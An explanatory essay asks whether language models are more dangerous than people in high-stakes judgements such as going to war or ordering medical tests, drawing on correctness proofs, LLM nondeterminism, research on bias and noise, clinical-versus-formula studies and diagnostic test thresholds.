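# Heuristic judgement in high-stakes decisions: are language models more dangerous than people?

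## Decisions that cannot be proved correct, and the argument about language models

Heuristic judgement means deciding by experience, rules of thumb or pattern recognition, without proof that the decision is right. Doctors rely on it when they order diagnostic tests, and governments rely on it when they go to war. People have recently begun to put such questions to language models, which are programs that generate text after being trained on large amounts of it. Critics object that nobody can guarantee what a language model will do, and defenders answer that the same is true of generals and doctors.

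Armies already use language models in wartime. *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) collected experts' statements in the first days of the American and Israeli war on Iran. In one of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, citing the Washington Post, described Maven, a targeting platform that ran on Anthropic's model Claude and generated hundreds of targets in order of priority, with coordinates. Feldstein did not say that a model chose to start the war, or how closely officers checked the target lists.

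### What a proof of correctness covers

A formal correctness guarantee is a proof that a procedure's output meets a stated specification for every permitted input. Sorting is the textbook case. Insertion sort takes a list of numbers and builds a new list by putting each number into its proper place among those it has already sorted. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, specifies a correct sorting program by two conditions, which must hold for every list:

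- The output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it holds the same numbers, each the same number of times.
- The output is in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it.

Both conditions are necessary. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the condition about order and be useless.

The proof is by induction. An empty list is already in order. Suppose the program correctly sorts every list of length *n*. Given a list of length *n* + 1, it sets the first number aside, sorts the other *n* (correctly, by supposition), and then inserts the first number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The result is in order and contains exactly the original numbers. So the program also sorts every list of length *n* + 1, and repeating this step covers every length. Testing could not establish this, because there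 are infinitely many lists.

Such proofs are worth the effort even for basic programs. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) covers a sorting method that programmers use in practice, and cites a 2015 paper in which de Gouw and colleagues showed that Java's library sort was broken.

But a program can be proved correct and still give the wrong answer if its specification is flawed. The computer scientist Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gave the example of a program that must split a number C into two factors, A and B. The specification requires that A × B = C. Someone enters 14, hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program has met its specification, but whoever wrote the specification forgot to rule out 1. If they then rule out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions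 agree, not that either fits the world.

In Smith's other example, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported on October 5, 1960, that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The radar had picked up the rising moon. The designers had not allowed for the moon, so a proof would have compared the program with a description of the sky without a moon, and the program would have passed. People caught the mistake by reasoning that tensions were low, the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, makes the general point that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

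### Why war and diagnostic tests fall outside it

Nobody can prove that a doctor was right to scan a patient with chest pain using only the rule "order the scan if it will do more good than harm". Somebody must first say how to weigh the radiation, the expense and the false alarms against a missed blood clot, and reasonable patients weigh these differently. People disagree far more about war. Smith imagined a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and a technician finally writes a program that responds to a change of two volts on a wire. It is unclear whose intention a proof of that program should use.

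The inputs are uncertain too. A sorting program receives a complete, exact list, but a doctor receives the patient's recollections, and a cabinet receives intelligence reports, some of which an adversary may have planted.

Some facts emerge only afterwards, or never. A scan will probably show whether the patient had a clot, but if the doctor sends the patient home without one, perhaps nobody finds out. After a war, no one ever learns whether the rival state would have backed down without it. Even a known outcome can mislead, because it may have been right to order a scan that found nothing.

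These difficulties vary in degree. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, contrasts programs that identify enemy vehicles with language models that help to plan operations. An operator may not know at the time whether the program has identified a vehicle correctly, and there is no proof in advance, but somebody can in principle check the judgement against a ground truth, or correct answer. Planning offers much less to check against. Ordering a scan is more like identifying a vehicle, while declaring war is among the hardest decisions to check.

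It would be a mistake to infer that proof has no place in such decisions. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, has a proof behind it. For a disease D and a positive test result +, it reads:

$$P(D\mid +)=\frac{P(+\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(+\mid D)\,P(D)+P(+\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

Bayes' rule is provably coherent, meaning that a person who plans to revise their probabilities in any other way will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a coherent answer can still be wrong, because it depends on the starting probability. Suppose a test detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. After a positive result, a doctor who initially thought the disease 10% likely should think it 50% likely, while a doctor who started at 1% should end up at about 8%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, yet their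 estimates for the same patient differ sixfold. A language model that applied the rule flawlessly would also need a starting figure, which has to come from a base rate (how common the condition is before any evidence about the case at hand) and from somebody's judgement about which group of patients this one belongs to.

### What a language model does

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. The program divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Each draw depends on the text so far, so one different token early on can lead to a different recommendation. This is the main reason the same prompt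 can yield different answers.

Users can turn the randomness off by setting a number called the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token, but the answers still vary. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers vary because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the program picks.

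He rewrote the routines to keep the order constant, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. It has not been adopted everywhere, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the variation as an ordinary feature of systems in use. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that, with the randomness on, the numerical effect occurs mainly in tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 and 1. If a yes-or-no recommendation depends on one such token, it presumably changes mainly in close cases.

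The advice cannot be guaranteed correct because there is no specification to check it against. He's result suggests that removing the randomness would not solve this, since a model that gives the same bad advice 1,000 times out of 1,000 has perfect run-to-run agreement but is no safer. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a study for the Australian Army, Freestone points out that each symbol in a programming language has one meaning and that the programmer must spell out everything the machine needs. Ordinary language is ambiguous and depends on context. A question like "Should we strike first?" does not define what counts as a correct answer, so a prover cannot verify one.

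### The argument from missing guarantees

*Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, a 2024 Foreign Affairs article by Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, makes the best-known version of the critics' case. It starts with how developers build language models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then adjust it towards answers that people have rated as preferable. They show the model examples of good behaviour, without installing any rules, and hope that it learns the principle behind the examples, which it may not.

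Premise 1: A wrong decision about war can cost a great many lives, and nobody can take it back.

Premise 2: Nobody should hand such a decision to a decision-maker whose choices nobody can guarantee to be safe.

Premise 3: Nobody can guarantee that a language model's choices will be safe, least of all in rare situations unlike its examples.

Conclusion: Nobody should hand such a decision to a language model.

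Premise 2 of my reconstruction is the weak point in any version of the argument. The conclusion depends mostly on it, and Lamparth and Schneider leave it implicit.

Their conclusion is also narrower than their title suggests. They accept language models for briefing summaries and for exploring alternatives alongside human planners, "stopping short of delegating decision-making for violence".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, asks for a different kind of guarantee, a statistical one. In the statements that Hendrix and colleagues collected, Khlaaf writes that language models are "far from the reliability and accuracy measures" that defence and other safety-critical systems have long had to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reproduce one scale of permitted failure rates. Its most lenient level allows failure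 on 1% to 10% of the occasions when someone needs the system, and its strictest on 0.001% to 0.01%. The developer has to show that, for a particular use, failures are rarer than a threshold society has already settled on, but doesn't have to prove anything about every possible input.

This version of the argument is better because a system could meet its standard. Khlaaf's evidence that language models fail is weaker. The statement gives their accuracy as "often" 50% without naming a task, so the figure cannot be compared with any threshold. Khlaaf also doubts that models can solve problems unlike their training data. That question needs experiments, but the demand for a demonstrated failure rate doesn't depend on the answer.

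### The parity reply

"People aren't provably 'correct', either," Smith wrote in 1985. Defenders of language models can build a reply on that remark:

Premise 1: Nobody can guarantee that a person's choices about war or medicine will be safe.

Premise 2: If the lack of a guarantee disqualified language models, it would disqualify people too.

Premise 3: Somebody or something has to decide, since doing nothing is also a choice.

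Conclusion: The lack of a guarantee cannot tell us whom to trust, and only a comparison of how people and models perform can.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, come close to this when they write that AI should face "the bar of human gameplay, not perfection". They mean players in research wargames, where a blunder only means running the game again, and they do not extend the standard to real command. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about transparency, meaning whether anyone can see how a decision was made. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, and Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) add that judges, recruiters and physicians are often just as opaque. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects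 that reasoning, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. None of this settles whether people or algorithms are more reliable, because a decision-maker can be opaque and still decide well.

Against a demand for proof, the parity reply seems to me decisive.

A hospital that required proof that its decisions were correct could not rely on its doctors or its software. The critics also leave out the errors made by the person who would decide in the model's place.

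The reply relies on a comparison but doesn't give its result, and for some decisions no comparison may be possible. Smith noted that nobody can try out a missile-defence program in a real nuclear war, and that a simulation only tests the program against its designers' assumptions about the world. People also offer assurances other than proof, because they build up a record and are held accountable for what they do. Smith's example of accountability is the soldier who faces a court-martial for murdering civilians, even under strict orders.

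Khlaaf and Myers West reject judging AI by comparison with people. They observe that classic studies of nuclear risk never compared reactors with people, since no amount of human labour could replace a reactor. That reason doesn't apply to ordering medical scans, which doctors already do and will go on doing if no machine does. Their case there has to rest on their other reason, that AI fails in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from people. If they are right, an AI could be much more or less dangerous than a person with the same error rate. Freestone goes further and advises against using language models for high-stakes tasks even if they become as reliable as communication between people.

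Smith also concluded that, because neither people nor machines can be proved correct, we should be uneasy about letting either a computer or a person decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe. Smith suggested negotiating treaties to slow the weapons down.

### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

"More dangerous than people" can mean at least three things, and those who disagree about language models often have different meanings in mind.

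**Are the errors more frequent?** Researchers would test this by giving people and models the same cases with the same information and counting the mistakes. A count alone leaves out a lot, including whether the errors lean consistently one way (bias), how much judgements of the same case vary (noise) and whether stated probabilities match what happens (calibration).

**Are the errors more harmful?** Suppose that in 1,000 cases, one adviser makes 2 errors that each do 100 units of harm, and another makes 50 errors that each do 1 unit. The first adviser makes far fewer errors but does four times the harm, 200 units against 50. Dividing each total by 1,000 gives the expected loss per case, which is the harm from each possible error multiplied by its probability, summed over all errors. In medicine one can at least try to calculate this, but for nuclear war nobody has good figures for either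 the probabilities or the harm.

**Are the errors harder to catch and correct?** The machine's error at Thule did not matter because people had time to doubt it and had information it lacked. Khlaaf, in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, doubts that people who double-check a model's work will catch every mistake. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects that as armed forces hand over more tasks to AI, people will be unable to supervise everything it does and will have to trust it. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second opinion because every copy has the same biases, as League and Dawson point out about wargames. A model could therefore make fewer mistakes than the doctors it advises and still do more harm, if the doctors would catch one another's mistakes but miss the model's.

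## What makes a judgement reliable

Counting a decision-maker's errors requires separating them from luck. A surgeon can be right to operate and still lose the patient, and a government can start a reckless war and win it. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Edwards: "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." Edwards sees a decision as a bet, which should be judged by the stakes and the odds at the time.

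People find it difficult to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, though 8% of patients die from the operation itself. The doctor chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds favoured operating in both cases. Even if the figure of 70 counts only patients who survive the operation, operating gives an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years, against 10 without it.

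Another case concerned the choice of a diagnostic test. Diseases A and B are equally likely, and treatment cures every patient with A but only a third of those with B. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of those with B, while Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. Assuming that treatment for the wrong disease does nothing, Test 1 leads to a cure in 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × ⅓ = 59.3% of cases. The figure for Test 2 is the same, so choosing Test 1 cannot be a mistake. But when Test 1 indicated A, the students rated the doctor's choice of test at −0.07 if the treatment worked and −1.30 if it failed.

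Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same bias when they repeated the experiment online with 692 people (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

Outcomes do carry some information. If nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reason to suspect a bad decision. With many similar decisions, people can also use the outcomes to estimate the odds. A hospital can do this with 1,000 scans, but there are too few comparable wars to do it for decisions about war.

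### Bias, noise and calibration

A judgement is accurate if it is close to the truth. Bias, the average error, and noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, both reduce accuracy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Evan Nesterak interviewed for *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, calls the equation that connects them trivial but extremely important. If the true value is *t* and the judgements *x*₁ to *x*ₙ have the average *x̄*, then

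$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-t)^2=(\bar{x}-t)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, which measures noise. This follows from writing each error as (*x̄* − *t*) + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) and squaring it. The cross term disappears from the average because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Suppose that 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a blood clot. A doctor who judges the same case three times puts the chance at 30%, 40% and 50%. The average is 40%, so the bias is 20 percentage points and its square is 400. The three answers lie 10, 0 and 10 points from their average, so the variance is (100 + 0 + 100)/3 = 66.7. The average of the three squared errors (100, 400 and 900) is 466.7, which equals the squared bias plus the variance, so most of this doctor's error is bias.

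If the three estimates came from a language model and an engineer removed the randomness, as Horace He did, the model would give the same one of the three answers every time. The squared error would fall to 100 if that answer was 30%, but rise to 900 if it was 50%. If each answer was equally likely to be the fixed one, the expected squared error would still be 466.7. Removing the randomness turns the noise into bias, which is harder to see. Averaging the three answers would work better, since it gives 40% and a squared error of 400, but more averaging would not reduce the error below that.

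Noise is easier to measure than bias because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. An organisation gives the same realistic case to people who do the same job and measures how much their answers vary, which Kahneman calls a noise audit. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was about 55%. A ministry could give one intelligence file to twenty officials, or to a language model twenty times. But if all twenty answers were biased in the same direction, the audit would not reveal the bias.

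The two audits would also measure different things. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a summary of the book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes three sources of noise. Some judges are harsher than others on average (level noise), people differ in how they respond to particular cases (pattern noise), and one radiologist may read the same mammogram differently on different days (occasion noise). Repeating a question to a single model captures only the equivalent of occasion noise. That alone could make the model look much steadier than a room of officials.

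Stated probabilities can also be tested for calibration. A doctor is well calibrated if, of the patients they give a 20% chance of a clot, about 20% turn out to have one. Checking this takes many patients, because each one either has a clot or doesn't. Calibration alone is not enough. If 10% of patients have clots, a doctor who gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help decide whom to scan.

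### Why error rates mislead

Mean squared error penalises an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size equally, and an error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Neither accounts for how much harm an error does, and a single severe error can do more harm than many minor ones. Suppose two advisers each handle 1,000 cases. Adviser A makes 100 errors that cause 1 unit of harm each, for a total of 100. Adviser B makes 20 errors, of which 19 cause 1 unit each and one causes 500, for a total of 519. B makes a fifth as many errors but does more than five times the harm, with an expected loss of 0.519 units per case compared with 0.1 for A. B would be the better adviser only if its worst error caused less than 81 units of harm.

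A trial might not reveal this. If B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the grave error in each case, the error will not appear in about 90% of trials of 100 cases, or in 37% of trials of 1,000. In those trials, B would look both more accurate and less harmful than A. This problem affects both people and models, and it is worst where the gravest errors are rarest, as we hope they are in decisions about nuclear weapons.

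### When experience produces skill

Since scoring is so difficult, one might hope to tell from a judge's experience whether to trust the judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when this is reasonable. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition succeeds. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

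In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a stored memory, which supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular incidents, they found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

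For this to work, two conditions have to hold:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next.
- The person must have had the chance to learn the cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement is real but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

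People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were plain. The physician felt patients' tongues to make each diagnosis, and the predictions always came true because the physician's hands were carrying typhoid from one patient to the next. Hogarth calls such an environment wicked because its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the judgement that led to it.

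Hogarth and colleagues make the idea more precise by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases they have to judge. They call the environment kind if the two sets match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, more experience may not help. One of their examples is a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never finds out how the others would have performed.

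Doctors who order tests are in a similar position to that manager. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, scans the 100 who look most worrying and finds 15 clots. The doctor gets prompt, clear feedback about those 100. If 5 of the other 900 also had clots, some of those five will go to a different hospital and some will recover, and the doctor may never hear about any of them. The doctor could therefore become very good at reading scans while remaining bad at deciding whom to scan.

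This may be why medicine is hard to classify. Kahneman and Klein count it as an environment of fairly high validity, whereas Hogarth, quoted in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game*, chose the emergency-room physician as his example of a wicked one. Both can be right, because an environment can be valid because the cues exist and still be wicked if nobody gets to learn them. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by Shanteau that places physicians both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it, depending on the task.

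Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as an activity that is very uncertain but in which better moves reliably improve the chances. They also say that long-term forecasts of political events have practically no validity. War can involve both kinds of judgement. A battalion commander deciding where to attack is playing something like poker. A cabinet deciding whether to attack at all must also predict how the rival's government, allies and population will behave for years afterwards, which is much closer to political forecasting. A general's skill at choosing where to attack is therefore no evidence of skill at predicting the political consequences of a war.

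The learning environment is also wicked, with nearly every kind of mismatch that Hogarth and colleagues describe. Leaders make few such decisions, the results take years to appear, and nobody sees the result of the other choice, as with the patients whom the doctor never scanned. Past wars may also have involved weapons and alliances unlike the present ones.

Hogarth and colleagues' point about systematic mismatches applies to any learner, including a language model. A model trains on more case reports and military history than any person could read, but more text does not correct a selective record. Doctors presumably publish unusual cases more often than ordinary ones, and historians write more about wars than about crises that did not lead to war. During initial training, the model gets immediate and exact feedback, but the feedback is about which word comes next in a text. It covers what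 happened to patients only where the text records it.

### Are rules of thumb a defect?

When people lack skill, their intuitions come from general-purpose rules of thumb. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much harm these rules do.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that heuristics lead to systematic error. In one experiment, participants read short descriptions of people supposedly picked at random from a group of 100. Some participants were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. One description was of Dick, who was 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked. The description favours neither profession, so participants should have put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 70% or 30%, depending on which group they were told about. Both sets of participants said 50%. Participants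 used the base rate correctly when they had no description, but ignored it when they had one to compare with a stereotype, even if the description was uninformative.

Tversky and Kahneman called such rules "quite useful" in general, but they claimed that the errors the rules cause are predictable. Such errors do not cancel out, so they belong to the bias term of the error equation.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that this research tradition compared people with the laws of logic and probability and treated every departure as a failure. They would instead judge a rule by how well it predicts new cases. One of their rules is take-the-best. A person using it to guess which of two cities is larger starts with the clue that has most often been right in the past, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one of the cities has a team, they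 choose that city and ignore everything else. Otherwise they go on to the next best clue, and stop at the first one that separates the cities.

Across 20 sets of data, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing all the clues together. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Tallying, which gives all the clues equal weight, also predicted new cases more accurately than regression.

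Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a version of the error equation:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Their "noise" is randomness in the data that no method can remove. Their "variance" is how much a method's answers change when it learns from a different sample, which is closer to what Kahneman calls noise. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but with few observations it also fits accidents of the sample, so its variance is high. They illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. When they fitted curves to samples of 30 days, the more complicated curves always matched the sample better, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. A crude rule adds some error from bias but may remove more error from variance.

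Simple rules do not always outperform complex ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed two artificial environments, and in one of them the take-the-best rule did worse than a more elaborate version of itself. Take-the-best did do better than a small neural network at comparing cities, but that is weak evidence about language models, which learn from far more data.

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument applies to quantities that people must estimate from limited experience. In the experiment with Dick, the researchers stated the base rate, so participants didn't have to estimate it. Ignoring it therefore did not reduce variance, and Tversky and Kahneman were right to call the answer a mistake. Ordering a test for a common disease often resembles that experiment, because large studies have already measured the base rate. Deciding whether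 to go to war is more like predicting a year's weather from a handful of days. A simple rule may well do better there than an elaborate analysis because there are so few past cases, but that shortage also makes it hard to find out which simple rule to use.

### Statistical rules against clinical judgement

In many fields, researchers have enough cases to compare expert judgement with a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the two methods. In clinical prediction, a person thinks informally about the available facts and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. Mechanical prediction uses an explicit procedure, such as an equation, to turn the same kind of facts into a forecast.

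Paul Meehl started the debate over whether formulas predict better than people with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 studies comparing the two. The predictions were about outcomes such as academic success and violence, and most of the human judges were clinical psychologists. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

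*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) was a larger test, combining 136 studies of human health and behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's account, formulas were superior in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and neither had an advantage in 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. That margin is modest, but formulas are inexpensive and seldom did worse than clinicians.

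Noise probably explains much of the gap. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's answers, weighting each score as the clinician seemed to. On new cases the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. An equation has no information that its clinician lacks, but it applies the same weights every time.

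Kahneman and Klein caution against concluding that clinicians are inept. The studies comparing clinicians with formulas mostly concerned outcomes that are hard to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies did not show clinicians missing strong, obvious cues that a formula had picked up. Formulas have their clearest advantage in two kinds of task. In one, the cues are weak, and people struggle to find them and use them consistently. In the other, the task is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention.

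Language models are algorithms too, but they share only some of the features that made the formulas accurate, so this record may not extend to them. Each formula was fitted to a measured outcome, such as whether patients relapsed. A general-purpose language model is mostly fitted to text and people's ratings instead. A formula also takes a short, fixed list of inputs, whereas a model responds to everything in the prompt, relevant or not.

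A language model has more in common with Goldberg's equations, because it is also built from records of human judgement. But Goldberg's method removed the clinicians' noise, whereas sampling a language model's answers adds noise. Averaging many answers would remove much of it but leave any bias the model learned from people's text and ratings. So Meehl's and Grove's results don't show that a language model will beat a doctor, but they do show that experience doesn't guarantee a doctor will beat even a very simple procedure, which counts against critics' assumption that human judgement is the safe default.

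Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building a formula: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Scanning for blood clots comes close to meeting all of these. A hospital could even use a language model to pick the relevant facts out of a patient's notes and a tested equation to weigh them. Nobody can fit such an equation for a decision to go to war, because there are too few similar cases and no agreed outcome.

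## How doctors decide to order a test

A medical test usually does the patient some harm, if only through cost, delay and false alarms. The information it gives the doctor is worth having only if it could change the treatment. If a doctor will prescribe antibiotics whatever the X-ray shows, the X-ray cannot improve the treatment, however accurate it is.

### The testing and treatment thresholds

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this idea into a method by deriving two probabilities of disease at which the best decision changes. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should order the test and treat only if it is positive.

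To find the thresholds, compare what each option can be expected to achieve. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treating a sick patient does *B* units of good, treating a healthy one does *H* units of harm, and the test itself does *T* units of harm. The test detects a share *s* of sick patients (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share *f* of healthy ones. If doing nothing counts as zero, the other two options are worth:

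$$\text{treat at once}=pB-(1-p)H$$

$$\text{test first}=psB-(1-p)fH-T$$

Testing beats doing nothing when the second expression is above zero, and treating at once beats testing when the first expression is larger than the second. Solving for *p* gives the two thresholds:

$$p_{\text{testing}}=\frac{fH+T}{sB+fH}\qquad p_{\text{test-treatment}}=\frac{(1-f)H-T}{(1-s)B+(1-f)H}$$

Suppose the test detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. Treatment does 10 units of good to the sick and 1 unit of harm to the healthy, and the test does 0.1 units of harm. The testing threshold is then 0.3/9.2, or about 3.3%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.7/1.8, or about 38.9%. If the test did 0.5 units of harm, as an invasive one might, it would be worth ordering only when the probability of disease was between 7.6% and 16.7%.

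If there were no test, the doctor should treat whenever *p* exceeded 1/11, or 9.1%. According to a report from the US National Academies, a test is useful only if its result can move the probability across this threshold.

An inflated estimate can make a needless test look justified. If a patient's chance of disease is really 1%, testing does 0.21 units of harm on average, so the doctor should do nothing. But a doctor who thinks the chance is 10% will expect the test to do 0.62 units of good, and will order it. If the test comes back positive, the doctor will put the probability of disease at 33% and treat the patient, even though the true probability is only 4%, which is too low to justify treatment.

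At higher probabilities of disease, overestimating the chance leads to too little testing rather than too much. A doctor who believes the chance is 50% when it is actually 20% will skip a useful test and treat at once.

Underestimates can do more harm. If the true chance of disease is 10% and the doctor puts it at 2%, the patient gets no test and loses the 0.62 units of good it would have done. That is three times the loss from the needless test at 1%. The loss is larger because missing the disease does ten times as much harm in this example as treating a healthy person. Other values could change the comparison.

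### How well doctors estimate the probabilities

The method needs a value for *p*, and doctors are poor at supplying one. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 492 were doctors and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Just over half of the whole group were still in training. The survey described four patients:

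- A 35-year-old smoker had a cough, a fever, worsening breathlessness and reduced breath sounds on one side. The question was whether she had pneumonia, and the test was a chest X-ray.
- A 45-year-old woman came for an annual visit with no symptoms and no particular risk factors for breast cancer. The test was a mammogram.
- A 43-year-old woman had atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and no risk factors. The test was an exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart.
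- A 65-year-old man had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The test was a urine culture for infection.

Practitioners estimated the probability of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out reference ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimates, with the reference ranges in brackets.

| Suspected disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
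|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

All twelve medians are too high. Morgan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the estimates made before the test, and the answers for a positive mammogram fit that explanation. That result should raise an estimate of 5% to between 41% and 63%, so the median of 50% is a reasonable revision of a starting figure that was too high. But a positive stress test should raise an estimate of 10% to about 20%, and the median answer was 70%. Practitioners therefore greatly overrated the stress test as well as the initial probability. With a negative mammogram they made the opposite mistake and typically left their estimate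 unchanged.

One question gave people all the numbers they needed to work out the chance that somebody with a positive test result has a disease. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is sick and about 50 who are healthy, so the correct answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The median answer was 95%. People seem to have ignored the base rate they were given, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with Dick. When asked about a negative result, they typically put the chance of disease at 5%, but it is zero because the test detects every case.

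Such mistakes may matter less if, as one participant told the researchers, doctors seldom think in probabilities. A doctor might choose the right treatment without being able to put a number on the risk. In the pneumonia case, for example, 72.5% of practitioners would still prescribe antibiotics after a clear X-ray. If missing pneumonia is ten times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly, that is the right decision even at the reference probability of 10% to 19%. But 99.6% would also prescribe them after a positive X-ray, so for most of these practitioners the result could not affect the choice to prescribe. The urine case is harder to defend, because 71% would give antibiotics after a positive culture to a man who probably had harmless bacteria.

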